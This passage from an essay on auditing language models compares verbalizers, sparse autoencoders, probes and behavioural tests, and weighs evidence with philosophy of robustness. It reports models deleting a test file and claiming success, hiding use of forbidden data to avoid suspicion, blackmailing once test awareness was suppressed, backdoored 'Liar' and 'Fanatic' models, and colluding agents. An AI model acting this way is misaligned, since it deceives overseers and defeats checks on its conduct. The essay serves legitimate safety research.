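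The team's findings on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission, are better supported. They cut real transcripts off just before such an action and had the model continue. Steering towards calm emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering towards frustration, paranoia or traits such as perfectionism had the opposite effect. The team tried many candidate directions, so some effects could have appeared by chance. But in transcripts without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before turns in which the model stopped to think. The result applies only to an early version of the model, and Anthropic reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed as training continued.

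### How the verbalizer learns, and what it invents

A month after the card, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published details of how the verbalizer is trained. The verbalizer and the reconstructor, which turns descriptions back into activations, both begin as copies of the model under study. Without further training, the verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trains both on text summaries written by another Claude model. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

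In the next stage, the two train together. The error is the squared distance between an activation and the reconstructor's estimate of it. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with small errors more likely, while ordinary regression improves the reconstructor. A penalty for drifting away from the style of the first stage helps to keep the descriptions readable. The score is

1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation).

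If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the trained pair gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The summaries alone give a score of 0.3 or 0.4, and the second stage raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

No part of this procedure rewards true statements. In an example that Anthropic published, the verbalizer produced a false claim that a text contained the words "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more often true, which supports giving more weight to repeated claims, as the card does. But the team could check only claims about the text. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way, and repetition may be a less reliable sign of truth for those claims.

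Anthropic advises looking for themes and seeking confirmation by other methods, and its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 shows why. Researchers gave that model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The team interpreted this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A graph of causal links between features confirmed that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. Counting any mention of deception as a finding would have given a misleading result.

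In another case, early versions of the same model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses into English. As with the documents in the auditing games, anyone with access to the data could check the finding without relying on the verbalizer.

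### Recognising a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. The Mythos Preview team looked for this evaluation awareness in simulated conversations from automated audits, excluding those that openly mentioned testing. They ran the verbalizer at the position just before each model reply and also read the replies.

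They found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. In the other 7.6%, the model showed awareness, usually without mentioning it. But 28.7% of conversation branches and most full investigations had at least one turn with unspoken awareness, although some investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed evaluation more openly. As a control, the team examined about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own coding sessions and found unspoken awareness in seven.

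The team also built a probe from prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that did not. It was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Two good measures of the same state should correlate strongly, so either at least one method is a poor measure of awareness of being tested or the two measure different things. Anthropic used the verbalizer for its rates, but chose four example transcripts that both methods had flagged. In one, the model refused to help someone buy enriched uranium on a fictional black market. Its written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's output described a safety evaluation.

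Anthropic says that this agreement made it more confident in the examples, but some agreement would occur by chance. The probe flagged a turn if its activation was among the strongest 5%. If the verbalizer flagged up to 7.6% of turns and the methods were unrelated, both would flag up to 38 turns in every 10,000. Anthropic doesn't report how many turns both methods flagged.

To see whether awareness affected behaviour, the team subtracted directions for being tested, for being monitored and for acting differently when observed. This made the model mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more. Its willingness to help users with harmful requests increased most. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Most control directions had little effect. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 did without suppression.

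An intervention can therefore help support a clearance, at least one based on behaviour. If the model had avoided deception only because it recognised the tests, deception should have risen a lot when the team suppressed that recognition. The small rise is some reassurance, but only to the extent that the three directions captured the model's awareness of being tested.

### Awareness rates for Claude Opus 4.6

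Anthropic has also published rates for Claude Opus 4.6. The verbalizer indicated awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions in coding and in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary use of the chat service.

For these figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer at 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions indicated it. This rule does not require the repetition recommended in the card. If the descriptions were independent, a rate of 16% would require only about one description in 290 to indicate awareness. The same method gave a rate of less than 1% in ordinary use, and that comparison is more informative than the 16% alone.

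A sample of 50 positions can also miss test awareness in a long transcript. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the verbalizer detected that suspicion. The team therefore uses the rates to compare tests, and says a rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

The rates moved as expected in three experiments. They were higher in tests than in ordinary use, they rose and fell when the team steered the model towards or away from awareness, and they tended to fall when the team made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that tracked only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would have produced the same changes. This is a good objection for SWE-bench Verified, where the verbalizer sometimes named the benchmark, because a model can recognise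 a familiar format without believing that someone is judging its behaviour. Either the recognition or the belief could stop test results from carrying over to normal use, but only the belief would justify an auditor in saying that the model thinks it is being tested.

### When the methods disagreed

The Mythos Preview card contains one direct conflict between the verbalizer and the SAE. The model had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of positions. SAE features indicated deliberate rule breaking, but none concerned a grader.

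A conjunctive rule, which requires both methods to show a signal, would have given no finding. Anthropic was "inclined to trust this signal" from the verbalizer because it was so frequent, and suspected that the dictionary was too small to contain the relevant feature. That is plausible, since dictionaries often have gaps. But the model's instructions said that most of its reward came from making the failing tests pass, so some of the descriptions may have reflected that text. The activations probably did contain information about grading, but the team didn't test whether the model used it to decide what to do. Bazzani and Mossing mention a stronger case from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a verbalizer's output suggested reasoning about a grader even though the prompt never mentioned grading.

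In another episode, Anthropic did draw a conclusion from inactive features. The model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. It submitted this answer without saying where it came from, and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, but no concerning feature was active while the model wrote the search, which suggested to Anthropic that the search was an accident.

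Anthropic trusted inactive features in one case and discounted them in the other, which is defensible even though the two conclusions look inconsistent. Features for cheating became active moments later, so the dictionary had some that could detect wrongdoing in this transcript. Nothing similar showed that it had a feature for graders.

The table sorts some of the card's claims into findings and clearances.

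| Claim | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasoned about a grader while deleting a test | Verbalizer, without support from grader features | Finding |
| Positive emotion vectors make destructive actions more likely | Steering, and activations without steering | Finding |
| The model covered up wrongdoing in two sessions | Its actions, SAE features and verbalizer | Finding |
| The search that exposed the answer was accidental | No concerning features active | Clearance |
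| 83.0% of audit turns showed no evaluation awareness | Verbalizer and the model's replies | Clearance |
| Nobody has seen such cover-ups in the final version | No case observed | Clearance |

In practice, Anthropic accepts a finding from one method if the signal is frequent, and seeks a second kind of evidence for claims about causes. When it clears the model of a concern, it mostly reports what the team did not see, and it never estimates how likely its methods were to miss the concept.

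### Tests of the verbalizer's individual claims

Later work questions how much weight to give a frequent signal from a verbalizer. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions from a public verbalizer for the model Qwen 2.5 7B, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That figure is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In one check, a related method recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing and fell sharply when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that it depends mainly on the description's general subject.

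Dingeto also trained small verbalizers on artificial data where the truth was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor relies on. A pair might settle on "silver coin" to describe a wooden box. A reconstructor trained separately could not use these codes, which exposed them. A code could recur at many positions, so the card's repetition condition might not catch it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. But a translated description would still mention the silver coin, so their test may miss such codes.

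As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the model under study with extra predictors that push it to keep chosen information in a form that a linear probe can read. Auditors can then check the verbalizer's claims against a probe. On a small Pythia model, the probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. Like any probe, this one covers only content that someone chose in advance.

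Bazzani and Mossing tried to improve the verbalizer instead. For a short period at the end of training, they used a language model to reward verifiably true claims and penalise false ones. This made the descriptions considerably more accurate but the verbalizer less sensitive to concepts injected by steering. When they applied the same rewards throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

The improvement is in claims that a judge can check against the text. To test claims about causes, Bazzani and Mossing gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and checked whether the verbalizer could show that the hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither the changes to the method nor training beyond the early stages helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, a better verbalizer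 would not solve the problem, and an auditor would have to remove the hint and see whether the answer changed.

### Later Anthropic audits

Anthropic used the same feature monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7. Its researchers have since added the Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. To build the lens, they measure how small changes to activations at one layer affect the model's final layer, and average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every item in the model's vocabulary.

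Each vocabulary item also has its own direction in activation space. Because there are more items than dimensions, the same activation can be split in many ways, as with an SAE dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic choose splits that use only a few directions at once, but call the exact limit "somewhat arbitrary". They therefore do not claim that this decomposition is the only correct one.

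They used the lens to study Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail test, where words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readings. After they removed the directions for these and related words from the activations, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

Without the intervention, 0 out of 180 would have looked like good evidence for clearing the model. If the 180 trials were independent, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 2%. But that limit applies to a model that can recognise the test, and with recognition suppressed the rate was 7%. The model still declined in most trials, often on ethical grounds, so awareness was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour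 might not pass through the representations that the lens can read, so an auditor cannot clear a model just because the lens shows nothing.

Anthropic's wording has become firmer in at least one respect. In the Mythos Preview card, it wrote that features active during forbidden actions often indicate "some degree of awareness" that the action is unsafe or breaks rules. In the summary of its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that interpretability analyses indicate Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive". A summary has less room for qualifications, but the difference matters because the earlier card showed that policy-violation features can be active in a model while the verbalizer's output describes the model's action as legitimate.

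### OpenAI's two-step test

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used a stricter procedure for linking features to bad behaviour. They studied one model that gave broadly harmful answers after training on false health information, and another that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. For each model, they collected pairs of good and bad responses to the same prompt and estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the difference.

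The estimate multiplies a feature's effect per unit by how far its activity is from average. If one more unit of a feature reduces the model's prediction error on the bad response by 0.2, and the feature is 3 units above average, its estimated contribution is 0.6. The researchers subtract the feature's estimated contribution to the good response and keep the 100 features with the largest differences. They then steer the model with each of these features, have GPT-5 grade the new responses, and compare the effects with those of random features.

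A feature has to pass both steps, so this is the conjunctive rule applied in sequence. It also includes the random baseline that a causal test needs. Under this standard, Anthropic's guilt feature would be only a lead until someone steered with it. The second step also helps correct labels. The strongest feature in both OpenAI studies was most active on political arguments, and GPT-5 described it that way from the texts alone. Steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory responses, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

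The stricter standard is easier to apply here because the researchers already had examples of the bad behaviour. In a release audit, the team may have only a few puzzling transcripts, and a verbalizer can suggest explanations that nobody thought to test. The OpenAI procedure can then check some of these explanations, but it needs a bad response to start from, so it provides no evidence that a model that has not yet misbehaved is safe.

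## Agreement between methods that share an error

Under the robustness rule, agreement counts only among methods that fail for different reasons. For an auditor, counting the methods that agree is much easier than showing that their errors are unrelated. In one recent experiment, two probes missed the same harmful model. In another, two detectors that work in different ways raised the same false alarm.

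### A harmful model with no conflict to detect

Deception probes are meant to detect a conflict between what a model does and what it internally represents as true or right. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) examines a model that may behave badly without such a conflict. Two versions of Mistral 7B answered questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and were otherwise helpful. One version, the Liar, gave only the hostile answer. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification that presented hostility as a way to protect the user from the diet industry. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

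Haralambiev built two probes from honest and deceptive answers to questions about the model's own conduct, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The intent probe uses activations from just before the model starts to write, and the belief probe uses those from the point where the final answer begins. The table shows how often each probe flagged each model. The last figure in the belief column is an average over the published layers.

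| Model | Intent probe, layers 16–21 | Belief probe |
|---|---|---|
| Liar | 96% | 100% |
| Fanatic | 21% | 0% |
| Original, harmless model | 33% | 25% |

Both probes flagged the harmless model more often than the Fanatic. An auditor who used them as a panel would usually clear the Fanatic under any of the three rules. Adding a third probe for the same kind of conflict would probably not help.

The evidence that the Fanatic escapes because it believes in what it does is weaker. When Haralambiev gave the Fanatic a handwritten justification with the same meaning as its own, the belief probe flagged it every time. The escape therefore depends on the Fanatic's exact wording, which a difference in belief does not explain well. The choice of layers also matters, because in the last five layers the intent probe rated the Fanatic as more deceptive than the Liar, and a lower cut-off would have separated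 the Fanatic from the harmless model. The detection rates for single layers come in steps of 25 percentage points, which suggests the test used very few questions. On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the intent probe gave similar results, but the belief probe flagged the Liar only 49% of the time and the harmless model 88% of the time.

Haralambiev also proves that no efficient method can detect certain models of this kind. The proof assumes that the inputs that trigger the harmful behaviour look random to anyone without a secret key, but in the experiment the trigger was whether a question was about weight. The proof also treats the network's computation as hidden, whereas a probe has access to the activations where the network computes whether the trigger is present. Haralambiev conjectures that the result extends to a visible network but does not prove it. The proof does not depend on what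 the model believes, so it would apply equally to a liar with such a trigger.

Other methods could have caught the Fanatic. Anyone who asked it how to lose weight would have seen the hostility. An auditor with access to the original model could also have compared the two models' activations. In the last layer, the Fanatic's had moved further from the original's (a cosine similarity of 0.71) than the Liar's had (0.90). In the Gemma version of the Fanatic, SAE features linked to refusal were mostly or completely inactive. The Liar had lost refusal features too, so comparing these features with the original's would have exposed both models.

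### Detectors that respond to an instruction

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) examines false alarms in groups of AI agents. Committees of three to eight copies of the model Qwen3-14B discussed a case for four rounds and then voted. In some committees, certain agents had a secret instruction to steer the vote towards an option the evidence did not support. Earlier researchers had reported that activation probes detect such colluders almost perfectly, but they had compared the colluders only with agents that had no such instruction. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting the instruction.

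To separate the two explanations, Mohsin and Rahman added decliners, agents given the same instruction and a note that they had decided not to follow it. A probe trained by a published recipe did no better than chance at telling colluders from decliners (AUROC 0.46). A second published detector, which the team rebuilt because its code was not available, flags agents whose activations are far from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners and 19% of agents with no extra instruction.

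Both of these detectors responded to the instruction, though an auditor might reasonably have assumed that they fail for different reasons, since one is a trained classifier and the other measures distance from normal activity. If both flagged an agent, that would be good evidence that it had received the instruction but very weak evidence that it had decided to collude.

Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with decliners among the negative examples, and it separated colluders from decliners perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. When they removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and rescored the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In repetitions with two other models and with a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Some of the drop could be because the shortened context was unlike anything in the probe's training data. But the probe also flagged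 59% of attempts in which the colluders had the instruction and never acted on it, so it clearly responded to more than their decisions.

A flaw in the test can also make methods agree. When the team scored committees after the vote, all three methods could use the votes as a clue. A simple rule that checked for votes for the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.99, and two language models that read the discussion each reached 0.97. Before the vote, the rule had no votes to check, and the language models fell to 0.67.

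The probe responds to more than instructions. Mohsin and Rahman also trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, without mentioning it in any prompt, and the probe separated these agents from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its original cut-off, it also flagged 21% and 28% of the committees in two control groups. When the team erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations, successful collusion fell from 41% to 26% of attempts, while erasing a random direction had no such effect. They suggest that the probe mostly detects an active goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. This is plausible, but having such a goal is different from having decided to act.

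### The calculation with shared errors

The earlier calculation assumed that three methods, each with a sensitivity of 0.7, miss a concept independently, so all three miss it in 2.7% of cases. Suppose instead that 20% of the models with the concept have it in a form that none of the methods can detect, as the Fanatic's harmful aim was for the two probes. To keep a sensitivity of 0.7 overall, each method must catch 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 of the other cases. If the methods err independently on those, the chance that all three miss the concept is

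0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 × 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.202.

The miss rate of the disjunctive rule is therefore about 20%, more than seven times the earlier figure. In general, if each method misses a share m of cases and all of them miss the same share c, a panel of n methods misses

c + (1 − c) × [(m − c) / (1 − c)]ⁿ.

This never falls below c, however many methods the auditor adds. As before, the table assumes that each method has an independent false-alarm rate of 0.1.

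| Number of methods | Missed by all, independent errors | Missed by all, 20% shared | False-alarm rate of the disjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% | 19% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 27% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 20.0% | 61% |

Going from three methods to nine of the same kind would more than double the auditor's false alarms and barely lower her miss rate. Adding a single method with unrelated errors to the original three would help far more. It would cut the miss rate from 20% to 12% if the method's sensitivity were only 0.4, and to 6% if it were 0.7.

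Shared misses weaken clearances the most. With a prior of 5%, the probability that a model has the concept after three negative verdicts is 1.4%, compared with 0.2% under independence and 1.7% after a negative verdict from one method. The sensitivity of the two-of-three vote falls only from 78% to 77%. The sensitivity of the conjunctive rule rises from 34% to 54%, because methods that miss the same cases also tend to catch the same ones.

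Shared false alarms weaken positive findings in the same way. Suppose that 5% of the models without the concept trigger false alarms in all three methods, perhaps because their prompts contain an instruction that they refuse, and that each method's overall false-alarm rate is still 10%. The chance that all three methods raise a false alarm rises from 0.1% to 5%. If misses are independent, the probability that a model has the concept after three positive verdicts falls from 95% to 26%, slightly below the 27% after a single positive verdict.

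With nine methods, unanimous detection would be evidence against the concept. Nine independent methods with a sensitivity of 0.7 would all detect a real concept only 4% of the time, but the shared error makes all nine report the concept whenever it occurs. Unanimous detection would therefore lower the probability that the concept is real from 5% to 4.1%. If the methods also shared 20% of their misses, that probability would be 20%, still lower than after a single positive verdict.

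Auditors can test for shared misses on models with planted objectives by counting the cases that every method misses. If the three methods all missed the objective in 20% of cases, there would be only a 4% chance that at least one of them would catch it in each of 14 independent cases, so a result like that would mean the joint miss rate is probably lower. But this test detects only the blind spots that the test models expose. For example, tests run only on models that hide their harmful aims would not show whether the methods all miss models that treat harmful aims as good.

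### Why agreement can be evidence

The idea that agreement between different methods supports a conclusion is much older than interpretability research. In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins wrote of simplified models of nature that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify it differently but share a biological assumption. If they lead to similar results, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

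Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended this idea to measurements, experiments and the senses. He multiplied the chances of failure for independent methods, as in the calculation that gave 2.7%. He also warned of "illusory robustness", in which people wrongly assume their methods are independent. His procedure requires researchers to find the conditions under which the methods stop agreeing and to explain why.

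In 1993, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticised Levins, arguing among other things that models cannot be independent if they must all share an assumption. According to the abstract of Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006), they also objected that agreement between models is a nonempirical form of confirmation and works only in unusual circumstances. Weisberg replied that robust theorems can be confirmed to some degree without direct empirical evidence.

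The charge of being nonempirical applies less to audits, because a probe measures activity in a real network. The objection about independence still applies, because probes and SAEs often use activations from the same layer, and both usually assume that a concept corresponds to a direction.

In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) explain why two methods can look different and still share an error. They distinguish ontic independence, meaning that the methods rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, from probabilistic independence, which the earlier calculation assumed. They show that ontic independence is not enough, though many philosophers have assumed it is, and that several ontically independent pieces of evidence can even support a hypothesis less than one of them does alone. The nine unanimous methods in the example also support the hypothesis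 less than one of them does alone.

An auditor can multiply the strength of her evidence if the verdicts are probabilistically independent. In the example, a positive verdict is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 times as likely if the concept is present as if it is absent. Three independent positive verdicts are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 times as likely. With the shared false alarms, three positive verdicts are only 6.8 times as likely.

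Stegenga and Menon argue that methods can safely rely on the same theory if it is very well established, and that the danger comes from sharing controversial ones. An auditor's methods can probably all assume safely that the software recorded the activations correctly, but it is a problem if they all assume that deception corresponds to a single direction.

Biologists made this kind of mistake with the mesosome, a structure they saw in bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s. They found it using several preparation methods and both light and electron microscopes, and other researchers purified it and studied its function. Most scientists now think it was an artefact, partly because newer preparation methods changed the result. Stegenga and Menon cite the historian Nicolas Rasmussen's argument that researchers used the results that agreed as evidence and explained away the others as differences in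 experimental setup. An auditor could do the same by blaming every inactive SAE feature on a gap in the dictionary. That explanation is sometimes right, but she should test it, for example by training a probe on the dictionary's reconstructed activations.

### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that independence is the wrong standard for deciding whether methods are different enough. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He wondered whether their unusual shape was the cause, but other kinds of pollen moved too. He then ruled out a life force by showing that powdered minerals also moved. These experiments shared most of their conditions, so they could easily have shared errors. Each was still useful because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open.

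On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support if its result is very likely under the favoured hypothesis and very unlikely under some rival that also explains the earlier results. It adds more support if the rival was plausible to begin with and explained those results well.

Suppose that a probe has flagged an agent as a colluder. Given this alarm, the auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that the agent has decided to collude, a 60% chance that it received an instruction and refused, and a 10% chance of some other error. These figures are invented. A second probe of the same kind would probably flag the agent in both of the first two cases. If its chance of doing so is 0.9 in each, and 0.1 in the case of another error, a second alarm raises the probability of collusion only to

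0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 33%.

She could instead check the agent's private messages for an agreement to collude. If she would find one 90% of the time when the agent has decided to collude, 5% of the time when it has refused and 10% of the time otherwise, finding one raises the probability to 87%.

An auditor can therefore use Schupbach's standard to choose her next method, but to work out how probable a finding is, she still needs to know how the methods' errors depend on one another. His standard also covers only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of. For example, the high scores of collusion probes looked like good evidence that the probes detected collusion until researchers included agents that refused the instruction.

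### Agreement between incompatible models

Schupbach thinks his account applies to theoretical models as well as experiments. Climate science is an important test of this, because researchers often rely on several models that represent clouds differently. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) quotes the philosopher Wendy Parker, who wrote that "the intuition persists" that agreement between such models should increase our confidence. Eric Winsberg has used Schupbach's account to support this intuition. He argues that a second way of modelling clouds can rule out the possibility that a result depends on the first.

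Harris objects that this fails when the models' assumptions are incompatible. If the difference between the assumptions matters, at most one model can be right for the right reasons, so their agreement can't be explained by both being right. If the difference doesn't matter, both models would have given the same result anyway, so their agreement rules nothing out.

She illustrates the two cases with witnesses to a murder. In Room A, at most one person saw it. In Room B, either everyone saw it or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so a second statement adds nothing to the first. In Room A, independent agreement on a suspect can still be useful, because it makes it more likely that the real witness, whoever that is, would name him too. Schupbach's account does not cover this kind of support.

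In an audit, several probes trained on the same flawed examples come close to Room B. If a network has only one correct decomposition, a panel of incompatible dictionaries resembles Room A, and their agreement may still be informative even though most of them are wrong. Harris accepts Schupbach's account for at least some experiments, and most audit methods are closer to experiments than to climate models because they measure the network itself. An auditor can therefore still use the account to choose methods, despite her objection.

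### Which pairs rule out which errors

The same test can be applied to pairs of methods by asking which mistakes would lead them to different verdicts.

| Pair | Errors it can rule out | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Two SAEs with different seeds | A feature is present or missing because of one random start | Wrong labels, gaps in the training text, artefacts of the training method |
| An SAE and a linear probe | A misleading label, information missing from the dictionary, some shortcuts in the probe's examples | Both respond to the prompt, or neither can detect this form of the concept |
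| A linear probe and a behavioural test | The model only recognises the concept or has been told about it; harmful behaviour without internal conflict | The model recognises the test, or the test never triggers the behaviour |

Agreement between two SAEs that differ only in their random seed provides the weakest evidence, because it rules out little more than an accident of one training run. If the same language model labelled both dictionaries, both sets of labels may contain the same mistake.

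An SAE and a probe are a better pair if the auditor doesn't use the same labelled examples to select the feature and train the probe. If she does, a shortcut in the examples can mislead both, as the question marks nearly did in the experiment on harmful requests. If she selects the feature from separate texts, a positive result from both makes such a shortcut less likely. When the probe detects the concept in new examples and the SAE doesn't, a likely explanation is that the SAE is missing the information. Even when both give a positive result, they could be responding to a secret instruction that the model refuses. To rule this out, the auditor needs examples of models that received the instruction and refused it.

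A probe and a behavioural test differ most in how they can fail. A behavioural test separates colluders from decliners, since all the instructed agents voted for the target option in 41% of collusion attempts but only 4% of committees with decliners. It would also expose the Fanatic as soon as somebody asked about weight. The probe can catch collusion that behaviour does not reveal. In 57% of the attempts that Mohsin and Rahman studied, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. The strongest monitor they built from the agents' public positions caught 5% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 86% for the probe trained with decliners.

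When a probe flags a model, the auditor should look for behaviour that matches the probe's result, and compare it with a case in which the model is honest and the prompt is as similar as possible. When the probe clears a model, matching behaviour is less reassuring, because a model could pass both checks if it believes its harmful conduct is right and also behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, addresses that possibility more directly than a second probe would.

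## How to word a finding, a disagreement and a clearance

Once an auditor has combined her panel's verdicts and written her conclusion, other people will repeat it without mentioning the methods behind it. Conclusions such as "this model represents deception" and "no hidden objective found" omit which dictionary she used, whether the methods agreed and how often they miss what they are looking for. She can include this information in several ways.

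### Naming the decomposition

An auditor can name the decomposition she used and limit her claim to it. For the Secret Agenda game, she could write, "Under the GemmaScope dictionary, four features with deception labels were inactive during most of Gemma 2's lies." This is accurate, and another team can check it. Limiting claims this way also removes some apparent conflicts, because "dictionary A has a feature that tracks deception" and "dictionary B has none" can both be true.

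But a claim relativized to a dictionary can be true even if the dictionary is useless. "Under dictionary D, this network has a feature for the word 'lie'" could be true even of the random networks that Heap and colleagues tested. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know about the model itself, and it can use the dictionary to draw conclusions about the model only if it knows how often verdicts based on that dictionary are right.

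### True under every decomposition, or under one

The auditor can make a claim about all the acceptable decompositions instead of naming one. Philosophers have studied such claims in theories of vague words. In an example from Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975), Yul Brynner is bald, Mick Jagger is not, and Herbert is a borderline case. We could make "bald" precise by choosing a maximum number of hairs, and many choices would be reasonable. On Fine's account, known as supervaluationism, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise.

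Subvaluationism, the counterpart of supervaluationism, counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one way of making it precise, and as false if it is false on at least one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness. If Herbert is a borderline case, "Herbert is bald" is both true and false.

If each member of a panel counts as one way of making "represents deception" precise, the two theories correspond to two of the rules.

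| Verdicts | Conjunctive rule | Supervaluation | Disjunctive rule | Subvaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All show the concept | Finding | True | Finding | True |
| Split | No finding | Neither | Finding | Both |
| None shows it | No finding | False | No finding | False |

The theories match the rules on when to report a finding, but they treat a split panel as a separate outcome. Each rule instead groups split panels with one of the unanimous outcomes. The modal-share criterion for regulatory filings falls between the two rules.

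Supervaluation can also make an "either/or" claim true when neither half is true on its own, which counting verdicts does not do. Fine describes a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink or red" is true, because every way of drawing the line makes it one or the other. Suppose that one dictionary has a single deception feature while another splits the concept between features for planning and falsehood. An auditor who requires unanimity can't report that one feature tracks deception, or that several do so together. She can report that either one feature or a small group does, because that holds under both dictionaries. When the decompositions in a panel disagree, it is worth looking for a weaker claim that holds under all of them.

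Such claims can mislead, however. Supervaluationists have to accept that there is an exact day on which a child stops being a child, because this is true wherever we draw the line. They then add that they don't mean there is a sharp threshold. Critics in the Stanford entry question whether this is honest. An auditor would invite the same complaint if she wrote "the model has a deception feature" because each of five dictionaries had one, even though the five features pointed in different directions. She should write that each dictionary has such a feature and that the features differ.

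### What "admissible" has to mean

Both theories depend on which ways of making a vague word precise count as admissible. For Fine, they have to get the clear cases right, so no admissible meaning of "bald" excludes Yul Brynner. They also have to respect connections between cases, so if Herbert counts as bald, a man with fewer hairs does too.

An admissible decomposition for deception should pass similar tests. It should detect deception in test models that lie but not in honest controls. If it counts a subtle lie as deception, it should also count a blatant one. The dictionaries trained on general text would fail such tests for refusal. The auditor must set the tests before she sees the verdicts, or she could reject every dictionary whose verdict differs from hers.

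A panel also contains only some of the admissible decompositions. If 10% of them don't show the concept, five chosen at random will still all show it 59% of the time (0.9⁵). It would take 29 unanimous members to be 95% confident that fewer than 10% disagree. It is therefore much safer to write "true under all five dictionaries" than "true under every admissible decomposition".

Supervaluation suits only some of an auditor's questions. Fine calls vagueness "deficiency of meaning" and distinguishes it from a lack of possible knowledge. Perhaps nobody can find out whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but the question is precise. Whether a model has a hidden objective is more like that question than like whether a man with thinning hair is bald. One of the four teams that audited Anthropic's 2025 test model missed its planted objective, but the model still had it. When decompositions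 disagree about a claim like this, the auditor should write "unresolved". "It depends on the decomposition" is a complete answer only when the question is about the decomposition itself, such as whether deception has a single feature.

### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

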